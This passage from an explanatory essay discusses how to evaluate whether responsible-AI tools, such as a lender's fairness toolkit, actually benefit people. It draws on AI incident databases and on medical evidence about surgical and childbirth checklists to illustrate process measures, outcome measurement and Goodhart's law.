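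The lender needs an early sign of what happens to people, and the gap in wrongful rejections is an obvious candidate. To test it, the lender could record which model version made each decision, follow applicants for two years, and check whether those assessed by versions with smaller gaps ended up better off. If the relationship held across many versions, later evaluators could rely on the gap without waiting two years.

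However, a relationship like this can stop holding once a tool targets the gap directly. Teams with good data may build models with small gaps and also set more affordable loan limits, and the affordable limits may be what helps borrowers. A toolkit that narrowed the gap without improving the data would then do little for them. Medical trials avoid assuming that lower blood pressure means fewer strokes by giving the drug to randomly chosen patients and measuring both. The lender could do much the same by continuing to follow everyone who applied during its randomised trial, whether or not the team that assessed them had the toolkit.

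Some effects build up so gradually that nobody can date them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice (2026)*, a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that public reports favour sudden and alarming events. Slower harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are therefore likely to be undercounted. Even among reported incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 1,036 of 1,901, and they used the date in the database for the other 865. An evaluator would have trouble identifying which version of a model caused the harm in nearly half of these cases.

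### Many people between the tool and the result

A fairness toolkit acts on a developer. Before the developer's work reaches an applicant, it passes through a team, the organisation that uses the model (the deployer), and often an employee who can overrule the model. Medical advice also passes through several people. *Awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence to type 2 diabetes mellitus guidelines*, a survey of Indonesian primary care physicians, found that doctors who knew about a guideline did not always adopt or follow it.

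Even if each step usually goes fairly well, the total effect can be small. Suppose defective models would reject 1,000 applicants who could repay a loan. The toolkit helps any one of them only if everything in this table happens. The probabilities are invented.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The toolkit reveals the gap in the model | 0.5 |
| The team changes the model | 0.4 |
| The changed model approves this applicant | 0.4 |
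| The loan officer accepts the model's decision | 0.8 |
| The applicant takes the loan | 0.9 |
| The loan leaves the applicant better off | 0.7 |

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.040

About 40 of the 1,000 applicants benefit. Another 17 take a loan without becoming better off, and some of them may be worse off. The evaluator would also have to subtract anyone the lender would have approved without the toolkit.

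This calculation is correct if each probability applies to cases in which all the earlier steps have happened. An evaluator is more likely to have separate averages, such as one from the toolkit's logs and another from a survey of borrowers. Multiplying those averages assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another.

That assumption is often wrong. Suppose half the models belong to committed teams, for which the first two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, and the other half belong to teams for which both are 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, but the toolkit now changes 32 per cent of the defective models instead of 20 per cent, and about 65 applicants benefit instead of 40. The estimate can also be too high. Loan officers may distrust newly approved applicants because they resemble people the lender used to reject. If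 officers accept the model's decision for only 40 per cent of these applicants, the number who benefit falls from the original 40 to 20.

Medical researchers can often avoid measuring every link by randomising patients or clinics at the start and counting outcomes at the end. The lender can try this too, but detecting such a small effect would require far more than its 40 teams. When a treatment goes wrong, a hospital can also check its records for who prescribed and gave it. The equivalent evidence about an AI system may be split between companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents (2025)* points out that developers have the documentation and access needed to diagnose failures in their own systems, but that outsiders cannot do so if the records stay inside the company.

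Even establishing who was involved can be difficult. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models independently identify the system's provider and deployer in a sample of incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but from 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers.

Incident records can also lead evaluators to focus on the wrong failure. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* assigns each incident one main failure, usually the one closest to the harm. An evaluator using such data might blame a chatbot's final answer and overlook a decision developers made months earlier, even though a responsible AI tool could have influenced only that decision.

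### No equivalent of survival

AI has no outcome as widely agreed on as survival is in medicine. Even for clinical AI, Jacob and colleagues found no universally accepted standard. They sorted the criteria from their 44 studies into seven clusters with 28 subdivisions.

Disagreement about what counts as a good outcome can determine whether a tool appears to work. Suppose the toolkit leads the lender to approve 100 more applicants from the disadvantaged group, of whom 85 repay and benefit while 15 default and suffer. If a default does five times as much harm as a successful loan does good, the toolkit has helped on balance:

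85 − (15 × 5) = 10

If a default does six times as much harm, the toolkit has hurt the group it was supposed to help:

85 − (15 × 6) = −5

Developers implicitly settle this question when they choose the toolkit's metric, but they should not settle it alone. The evaluator could ask applicants, including people who have defaulted, which outcomes matter to them and how they would weigh a default against a successful loan. The evaluator should ask before the results arrive, because otherwise the lender could choose the weighting that makes its toolkit look best. If applicants disagree, the evaluator should report successful loans and defaults separately rather than combine them into one score.

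Research linking development practices to harm is also lacking. Berman and colleagues describe how the US Department of Education set up the What Works Clearinghouse to assess the quality of evaluations in education and collect them in one place, but responsible AI has no comparable body of evidence.

Incident records could help fill this gap, but they seldom describe how developers built the system. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosures about AI agents, with whatever information was available about safeguards. It leaves the performance of those safeguards out of its statistics because too few sources described it.

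If companies opened their development records, researchers could borrow the case-control study from medicine, which starts with people who already have a disease and compares their histories with those of similar people who do not. Suppose researchers found 40 models that had harmed people and 40 similar models that had not. If the developers of 10 harmful models and 20 harmless ones had held an ethics workshop, the odds ratio would be:

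(10 ÷ 30) ÷ (20 ÷ 20) = 0.33

If harmful models are rare, this means a workshop is associated with about a third of the risk found without one. Researchers can calculate this ratio without knowing how many models are in use. But it would not prove that workshops prevent harm, because careful companies may both hold more workshops and test their models better.

### Incident databases

Incident databases are the easiest evidence of harm to obtain. The AI Incident Database, which relies on public reports, had reached incident number 1697 by late September 2026. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds events automatically in the news. Allmendinger and colleagues combined these two sources with a third repository, AIAAIC, and removed duplicates.

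| Collection | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers up to 1697 (September 2026) | Alleged harms and near harms |
| OECD | About 18,935 (November 2026) | Incidents, and hazards that could lead to one |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 (January 2016 to September 2026) | Distinct incidents from three databases, without the OECD's hazards |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 (2022 to September 2026) | Disclosures about AI agents, including demonstrations that harmed nobody |

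The totals differ partly because definitions of an incident differ. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring (2026)* notes that the AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, while the OECD classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards. In November 2026, the OECD's hazards included a forecast that Germany would lose about 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

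None of these totals is a rate. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

Reports = systems in use × harms per system × share of harms that somebody reports

An incident database gives only the number of reports. In *TIME*, Booth (2026) wrote that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, which would mean 2.25 times as many reports in 2024 as in 2022. Assuming people reported the same share of harms in both years, harms per system fell by a quarter if the number of systems in use tripled, but rose by an eighth if it only doubled. The OECD also gives incidents as a share of all AI news. This share has fallen, but the amount of AI news measures journalists' interest rather than how many systems people use.

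The share of harms that get reported is also unknown, and it changes with how hard people look for them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Many came from Kosovo because Atherton had searched its local news, and Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. The database also added a wrongful arrest in Maryland that dated from 2021.

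Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents from OpenAI and others. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, but the total far exceeds the 487 disclosures in the public registry.

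Percentages from a database can be just as misleading as totals. In the Agent Incident Registry, 81 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted (24 per cent) involved actual harm. That percentage depends on how many researchers' reports the registry contains, so it does not show how often agent failures hurt people. Across the whole registry, 5 of the 285 vulnerabilities and demonstrations that researchers disclosed involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the 202 attacks and spontaneous failures seen in use. When Kumar and colleagues removed the records from a single website, the percentage rose from 24 to 31.

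The lender's evaluator cannot use incident counts to judge the toolkit, because the lender's 40 models may never appear in any incident database. The Agent Incident Registry excludes conventional models that decide who is eligible for something, even if they wrongly reject many people. The databases are more useful for deciding which harms to look for. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to classify incidents by severity and other attributes, which could help an evaluator find rare but serious harms that the lender had not considered.

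### Complaints, audits and people's own judgements

Complaints come closer to the lender's own applicants, but people can complain only if they know that something happened and where to report it. Suppose the lender wrongly rejects 1,000 people, 20 per cent of them learn that a model was involved, and a tenth of those complain:

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 complaints

The toolkit then reduces wrongful rejections to 700 and also prompts the lender to explain its decisions, so that 60 per cent of rejected applicants learn about the model:

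700 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 42 complaints

Complaints have more than doubled even though the lender is treating people better. The evaluator should therefore track how many people know about the model and how easily they can complain. Gaikwad and colleagues recommend giving each system an identifier that links complaints to it and naming the office that must reply. The lender could add the model's version number so the evaluator can match each complaint to a release.

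An outcome audit doesn't depend on people coming forward, because the auditor draws a random sample from everyone the system has assessed and finds out what happened to them. For face recognition, an outcome audit would follow people whom the police had stopped because of a match, rather than measure errors on test photographs as the audits of face-recognition products did. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems (2026)* argues that deployers' own data is the most direct way to find out the total number of cases from which the failures came. It also recommends recording near misses, which for the lender would include wrongful rejections that a loan officer reversed.

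An audit can mislead if the auditor can't trace everyone in the sample. Suppose the lender's auditor samples 1,000 applicants and can trace 600 of them two years later, of whom 60, or 10 per cent, are in serious debt. If none of the other 400 is in serious debt, the true rate is 6 per cent, and if all of them are, it is 46 per cent. People in financial trouble may be the hardest to find, so the auditor should publish this range as well as the 10 per cent. Hospitals lose track of patients too, but they can often check a national register to see who has died.

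Audits show what happened to people but not whether they consider it a good result, so the evaluator should also ask them. People's own accounts are often missing. Journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms described all 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, and none of the records contained a child's own account. In medicine, hip replacement patients rate their pain and mobility on standard questionnaires before and after surgery. The lender could ask applicants whether they understood the decision, whether they could challenge it, and how the loan or rejection had affected their lives.

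These answers also have limits. Rejected applicants cannot know whether a different model would have approved them, and a borrower may be satisfied with a loan that costs more than a neighbour's. Applicants are the best judges of which outcomes matter to them, but the lender's records are better evidence of whether the model treated them differently from other people.

### A clinical AI agent whose results can be followed

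Some deployments are contained enough for an evaluator to follow much of the chain. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) studied Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to medical appointments and turns them into updates to the patient's electronic health record. Canvas Medical, which makes both the agent and the record system, employed four of the paper's nine authors, including the lead. Every appointment has a known patient and clinician, and the software can log each step from the recording to the update.

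Clinicians submitted 107 comments between September and December 2025, and the company linked each one to an internal investigation. One clinician complained that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The company traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking, so it rewrote them and switched to a different speech-recognition service. Complaints of this kind then fell to two. This is unusually good evidence that a report led developers to change a system. However, the company made both changes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the drop in complaints.

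The company also tested seven versions of the agent on 823 cases, 736 of which came from real appointments. Clinicians had written criteria for what a good record of each case should contain. The median score rose from 84 to about 95 per cent, but the company's system of feedback and testing may not be the main reason. The first four versions, which included new instructions and a new structure, all scored between 83 and 84 per cent. The improvement came with the fifth version, when the company adopted newer language models. Shah and colleagues suggest that the newer models contributed more than the changes to the agent's instructions and structure.

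The clinicians' comments are harder to interpret. Error reports fell from 78.6 per cent of comments in September to 30.0 per cent in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3 to 45.0 per cent. The paper does not give the number of comments in each month, but these percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. It also does not give the number of appointments they covered, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. The clinicians were early adopters, who may have been keener than most to report problems.

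The study also doesn't measure whether anyone received the wrong treatment because of an error or better treatment because of a correction. It measures only the quality of the records and clinicians' opinions of the agent. Errors in records can matter to patients. In one case in the AI Incident Database, an AI scribe reportedly added a false claim to the medical record of Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, saying that she used psychedelic mushrooms.

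Canvas Medical could extend its study to patients more easily than the lender could follow its applicants. It could draw a random sample of appointments from its logs, have clinicians compare each recording with the resulting record, and check whether patients with errors in their records received a wrong prescription or missed a test. The sample size would supply the denominator that the 107 comments lack. To find out whether the feedback system itself helps patients, the company would still need a comparison. For example, it could correct reported errors immediately in some randomly chosen clinics and on the usual release schedule in others, with an exception for any error that could endanger a patient.

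## Testing the links and recognising false success

An evaluator who cannot track a model's effects on people has to treat frequent use of a toolkit as a sign of fairer models, or fairer models as a sign that applicants are better off. These inferences hold only if improvement at one level leads to improvement at the next. Medical researchers have tested such links for decades, with mixed results.

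### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a 19-item checklist for surgery. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Among other things, they confirm the patient's identity, introduce themselves by name and check that the patient has had any antibiotics they need.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. The researchers also measured process, and the share of patients for whom staff carried out all six safety steps rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent.

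Process and outcome therefore improved together overall, but the results for individual hospitals are less tidy.

| Hospital | Patients who received all six steps, before and after | Patients with complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1%, 94.2% | 11.6%, 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6%, 55.3% | 7.8%, 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8%, 51.0% | 13.5%, 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1%, 63.7% | 7.5%, 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0%, 0.0% | 21.4%, 5.5% |
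| 6 | 1.4%, 18.1% | 10.1%, 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7%, 92.1% | 12.4%, 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0%, 51.7% | 6.1%, 3.6% |

Complications fell most at hospitals 5 and 1, where the process measure barely moved. The measure required all six steps, and staff at hospital 5 never recorded a proper assessment of the patient's airway after the checklist arrived. The hospital's score therefore stayed at zero, even though the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8 to 96.2 per cent. Infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent.

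The fall in complications at Hospital 1 is harder to explain because its staff already carried out nearly all the steps. Something else must have caused it. It could have been the team briefings, which the researchers could not measure, or something unrelated to the checklist. The study had no control group of hospitals without the checklist to help distinguish between these explanations.

### The dispute over Ontario

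Ontario began requiring hospitals in July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist, more than 200,000 operations in all. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations between April and June 2010 and in at least 98 per cent from then on.

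Supporters of the checklist replied that many surgical teams had probably not used it properly. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose research team helped develop the checklist, compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody checks whether the patients took the drug. He pointed out that almost all UK hospitals had reported adopting the checklist, yet observers found staff following its critical elements in only 9 per cent of cases. Bryce Taylor, who had helped lead Toronto's part of the 2009 study, wrote with colleagues in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* that nobody audited Ontario's figures. They added that even at Urbach's own institution, some surgeons needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously.

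Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety, thought Ontario had underestimated the task. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he said the checklist is meant to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, a big change where the surgeon has traditionally been in charge. Nearly all of Ontario's hospitals had run some educational programme, but the province had not required formal team training.

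Urbach's team had itself suggested poor adherence as one explanation. In a later reply to critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), they observed that few people considered that the checklist might not be effective. Research on preventable deaths made it implausible that a checklist could halve deaths, and North American hospitals had required many of its items for years. They also noted that before-and-after studies tend to exaggerate benefits.

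Gawande also argued that the study was too small, partly because a fifth of the operations were on eyes, where deaths are extremely rare. Urbach and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that a study of this size would have detected the large effects that others had found. Both arguments are reasonable. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase. With a starting rate of 71 deaths per 10,000 operations, that means between about 14 fewer deaths and 2 more. Halving the death rate would have meant about 35 fewer, which the data rule out for Ontario's programme, but a smaller benefit remains quite possible.

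Taylor and colleagues made the opposite mistake by claiming too much. They concluded with "a 93% confidence level" that about 70 people had died because teams did not use the checklist, based on a p-value of 0.07 in one of the study's analyses. A p-value of 0.07 means that, if the checklist had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 7 per cent of the time, so it does not show that the checklist has a 93 per cent chance of working.

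Later research has not settled the dispute. In a 2019 debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Haynes and Gawande cited South Carolina, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22 per cent in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training. Urbach and another surgeon, Justin Dimick, replied that statewide deaths had not fallen, and that hospitals that complete a demanding programme differ from those that do not. The only published randomised trial they knew of, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) appraised three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. All three associated the checklist with fewer deaths and complications, but confidence in their results was critically low.

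The Ontario results are good evidence that telling hospitals to report checklist use does not halve deaths, at least within the first six months, but they are weak evidence of what the checklist can do when a team uses it well.

### Whether better care predicts fewer deaths

If good process reliably led to good outcomes, hospitals that gave better care would have lower death rates after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford (2007), in *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates…*, searched 6,456 papers and found 36 studies that had compared the two. Some studies examined several kinds of care, giving 51 relationships. Better care went with lower mortality in 26 of them and with higher mortality in nine, and there was no correlation in the other 16. In three of the 26, the result depended on a single unusual hospital.

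This count does not show that good care fails to save lives. Many hospitals treat too few patients for a study to detect a real difference in deaths, and adjustment can miss differences in how ill the patients were. Some studies also compared the care of one group of patients with deaths across the whole hospital. The lender's evaluator would make the same mistake by comparing how often the mortgage teams use the toolkit with the average gap across all the lender's models.

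Inferring a bad process from a bad outcome is also risky. Pitches and colleagues describe a simulation in which 10 per cent of hospitals gave poor care. In those hospitals, better care could have prevented a quarter of deaths, compared with 5 per cent elsewhere. Even with such a large difference, high death rates identified only 35 per cent of the poor hospitals, and about half of the hospitals identified did not give poor care.

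A French study produced similarly patchy results. In *Hospital quality measures*, Ngantcha, Le-Pogam and colleagues (2017) compared five process indicators that French hospitals had to collect in 2009 with deaths within 30, 60 and 90 days of admission, relative to the number expected for each hospital's patients. Each indicator was based on 60 to 80 patients' records per hospital. Samples that small make the indicators imprecise, so the researchers corrected statistically for measurement error.

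Four of the 15 comparisons showed a significant association with lower mortality. Three of these involved the same indicator, whether staff had recorded the patient's weight within two days. The fourth linked complete anaesthetic records to fewer deaths within 30 days. Simple correlations that did not correct for measurement error were significant in nine of the 15, so an evaluator who relied on them could easily have reported a much stronger link.

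Weighing a patient can reveal malnutrition but does not treat anything, and it may mainly be a sign of a well-run ward. By contrast, the study found no significant association for prescribing four recommended drugs after a heart attack, even though three of them belong to the proven types of treatment in Mant and Hicks's comparison. That estimate was so imprecise that it is almost no evidence for or against an association. Whether a process measure predicts outcomes therefore does not by itself show whether the process improves them.

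A randomised trial of another WHO checklist shows how misleading such correlations can be. *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* reports on 60 pairs of health facilities in Uttar Pradesh. Half received eight months of coaching in using the checklist. After two months, birth attendants in the coached group carried out 73 per cent of 18 essential practices, compared with 42 per cent in the control group. After 12 months the shares were 62 and 44 per cent. But among more than 157,000 women, the share of births followed by a death or serious harm to the mother was 15.1 per cent with coaching and 15.3 per cent without.

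Researchers then looked more closely at 3,274 births that they had observed during the trial. In *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, each additional practice went with 18 per cent lower odds that the baby would be stillborn or die within a week. If that association were wholly causal, the programme should have saved many babies. The gap between the groups after 12 months was 18 percentage points, or about 3.2 of the 18 practices:

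0.82^3.2 = 0.53

The odds of death would have fallen by nearly half, yet the trial found no reduction. Perhaps attendants manage more of the practices when a birth is straightforward, or better-equipped facilities have both higher adherence and fewer deaths. Coaching may also have added the less important practices. Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020) found in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes* that more frequent coaching was associated with higher adherence but not with better health.

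The lender could make this mistake if it found that the teams that run the most disaggregated evaluations also release the fairest models. A team with plenty of time and good data can do both. Teams may also skip the toolkit for urgent releases, which are more likely to have problems anyway. Something similar probably happened in a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, where the odds of death fell by 77 per cent among patients whose teams fully completed the checklist but rose by 57 per cent among those whose teams did not complete it at all. Comparing the randomly assigned groups as a whole avoids this problem.

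### Completed checklists and unchanged models

Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect completion without a clear improvement in results, and a company could do the same with an AI checklist. Suppose that 60 of the lender's 200 releases would exceed its limit, and that using the toolkit properly corrects half of the defective models it covers. Teams report using it for 98 per cent of releases. If the reports are true, the toolkit should correct about 29 models:

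60 × 0.98 × 0.5 = 29.4

If teams actually use it properly for only 9 per cent of releases, as in the UK observations, it will correct about three:

60 × 0.09 × 0.5 = 2.7

An evaluator who trusted the reports could wrongly conclude that the toolkit has succeeded, because nearly every team appears to use it, or that it does not work, because the models have hardly changed. The evaluator can avoid both errors by checking 20 randomly chosen releases against the saved models and logs. Nearly all 20 will show proper use if the reports are accurate, but only about two will if the true rate is 9 per cent.

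### Faithful use of a faulty method

Using a tool perfectly will not help if it recommends a bad method. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, reviewed AI governance tools for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. Their definition covers guidance, questionnaires and software that governments and international organisations publish to help people manage AI risks. More than 38 per cent of the tools they reviewed mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that researchers had shown to be problematic. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* gives the number reviewed as 18, so the figure represents seven tools.

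The finding shows that official publication does not guarantee quality. It does not show that 38 per cent of all such tools give bad advice, because the sample is small and a tool that only mentioned one of the measures would count. Kaye and Dixon also found at least 12 entries with these measures in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, and noted that tools often lack documentation, testing requirements or a way for users to give feedback.

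One of their concerns is "off-label" use, which means applying a measure outside the setting it was designed for. Suppose the lender's toolkit borrowed the 0.8 threshold that US regulators use for hiring. The lender receives 1,000 applications from the disadvantaged group and 1,000 from other people, and 600 applicants in each group would repay.

| Group | Approved | Approved and would repay | Wrongly rejected |
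|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 480 | 420 | 180 of 600 (30%) |
| Others | 600 | 540 | 60 of 600 (10%) |

The ratio of approval rates is 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.8, so the model passes the toolkit's test. But it wrongly rejects people in the disadvantaged group three times as often as others, a gap of 20 percentage points. A team could follow the toolkit's instructions exactly, record a pass and release this model.

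Process measures cannot reveal this fault, because the team has followed every step in the toolkit. The evaluator should test the method separately, ideally before the lender adopts the toolkit. They could run the method on old models for which the lender has good evidence of who would have repaid, then count how many of the known gaps it finds. If the method misses most of them, there is little point in persuading more teams to use the toolkit.

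### When a measure becomes a target

A process measure is useful because it usually goes with something harder to observe. For example, a team that completes an evaluation has usually thought about the results. But if managers start to reward completion, the team has a reason to complete evaluations even if nobody thinks about the results. Completion then rises without any increase in the thinking it was supposed to indicate. This problem is often called Goodhart's law.

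Ontario's surgical checklist is a likely medical example of false success. As Urbach and colleagues explain in their reply, checklist completion was one of only 10 patient safety indicators that the province required hospitals to report, and from January 2011 the national accreditation body required hospitals to use a checklist. A hospital's reputation and accreditation therefore depended partly on this measure. Often, a nurse in the same operating theatre decided whether the team had completed the checklist, and would have had to report colleagues for skipping it. In the first half of 2013, almost all of 97 large community hospitals reported completion rates of 99 or 100 per cent.

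Public reporting may well have led some teams to use the checklist properly, and Taylor and colleagues accept that it raised the checklist's profile. Nobody independently measured use across the province before and after reporting began, so we don't know how much of the increase was real.

Suppose teams at the lender evaluate 100 of their 200 releases in the first year and change 15 models because of the results. Managers then start counting completed evaluations towards bonuses. In the second year, teams evaluate 196 releases but still change only 15 models, so the share of evaluations that lead to a change falls from 15 to under 8 per cent. The additional evaluations may have covered models with no gaps, or teams may have run them just to earn the bonus. Repeating a random sample of the evaluations would help the evaluator tell which explanation is right.

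Rewarding smaller gaps instead would not remove the problem, because teams can improve a fairness score without treating applicants better. The lender can reduce the problem by having someone outside the team check a random sample of releases and keeping at least one measure that does not affect anyone's pay. The evaluator should also retest the link between process and the built system after any change in rewards, since evidence gathered under the old rewards may no longer apply.

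### Diagnosing the lender's results

The table lists four patterns that the lender's evaluator might find, with the claim that each one supports.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure up, process flat | Deadlines take up the time set aside for the toolkit; it does not work with the teams' data; teams already evaluate their models in other ways | Ask developers about a recent release for which they did not use the toolkit, and look for evaluations run with other software | The lender has made the toolkit available, but there is no evidence that it has changed how teams work |
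| Process up, built system flat | Teams complete evaluations without acting on them; nobody has authority to delay a release; the toolkit's method is faulty; few models had gaps; the study is too small | Repeat a random sample of evaluations, test the toolkit on models with known gaps, and trace several findings to a decision | Teams evaluate more releases, but the study has not detected fairer models; report the range of effects it cannot rule out |
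| Built system better, outcomes unknown | Too little time has passed; the lender cannot trace applicants; loan officers may overrule the model | Compare loan officers' decisions with the model's, and follow a random sample of applicants | Released models have smaller gaps, and the toolkit caused this if a sound comparison supports it; make no claim about applicants' lives |
| Built system better without tool use | Better data; a regulator's inquiry; methods copied from other teams; an easier test | Run the old and new models on the same test, look for the same improvement in control teams, and retrain an old model on the new data | The models have improved, but there is no evidence that the toolkit was responsible |

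The first pattern has occurred before, in New York City hospitals whose accreditation was not independently related to the quality of their care. The second pattern resembles the childbirth trial, although that trial also measured outcomes. The lender has only 40 teams, so it may also see the second pattern because its study is too small to detect a real improvement.

In the third pattern, the evaluator must first check that the improvement is real, because a fairness score can rise when a team changes the test or makes results worse for everyone else. In the fourth, the toolkit may still have had an influence. Developers may have learned from it how to look for gaps and then written their own tests, in which case the logs would show no use. Messages, shared code or dated changes to a team's tests could be evidence of this.

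Averaging across teams can make two of these patterns look like a success when combined. Suppose 20 teams have the toolkit, and none evaluated its models before getting it. Ten now evaluate 80 per cent of their releases, but their models' gaps stay at 8 percentage points. The other ten never open the toolkit, but new income data cuts their models' gaps from 8 points to 4.

| Teams | Releases evaluated, before and after | Average gap, before and after |
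|---|---|---|
| Ten that use the toolkit | 0%, 80% | 8 points, 8 points |
| Ten that do not | 0%, 0% | 8 points, 4 points |
| All 20 | 0%, 40% | 8 points, 6 points |

Evaluations have risen and gaps have narrowed across the 20 teams as a whole, but none of the improvement came from the teams that used the toolkit. The lender might wrongly credit the toolkit if it looked only at the combined results. Each team has only five releases a year, so its results are too erratic to diagnose alone. The evaluator should instead group teams by characteristics known before the toolkit arrived, such as loan type, and compare each group with control teams of the same type. If the control teams that received the new income data improved just as much, the data is the better explanation.
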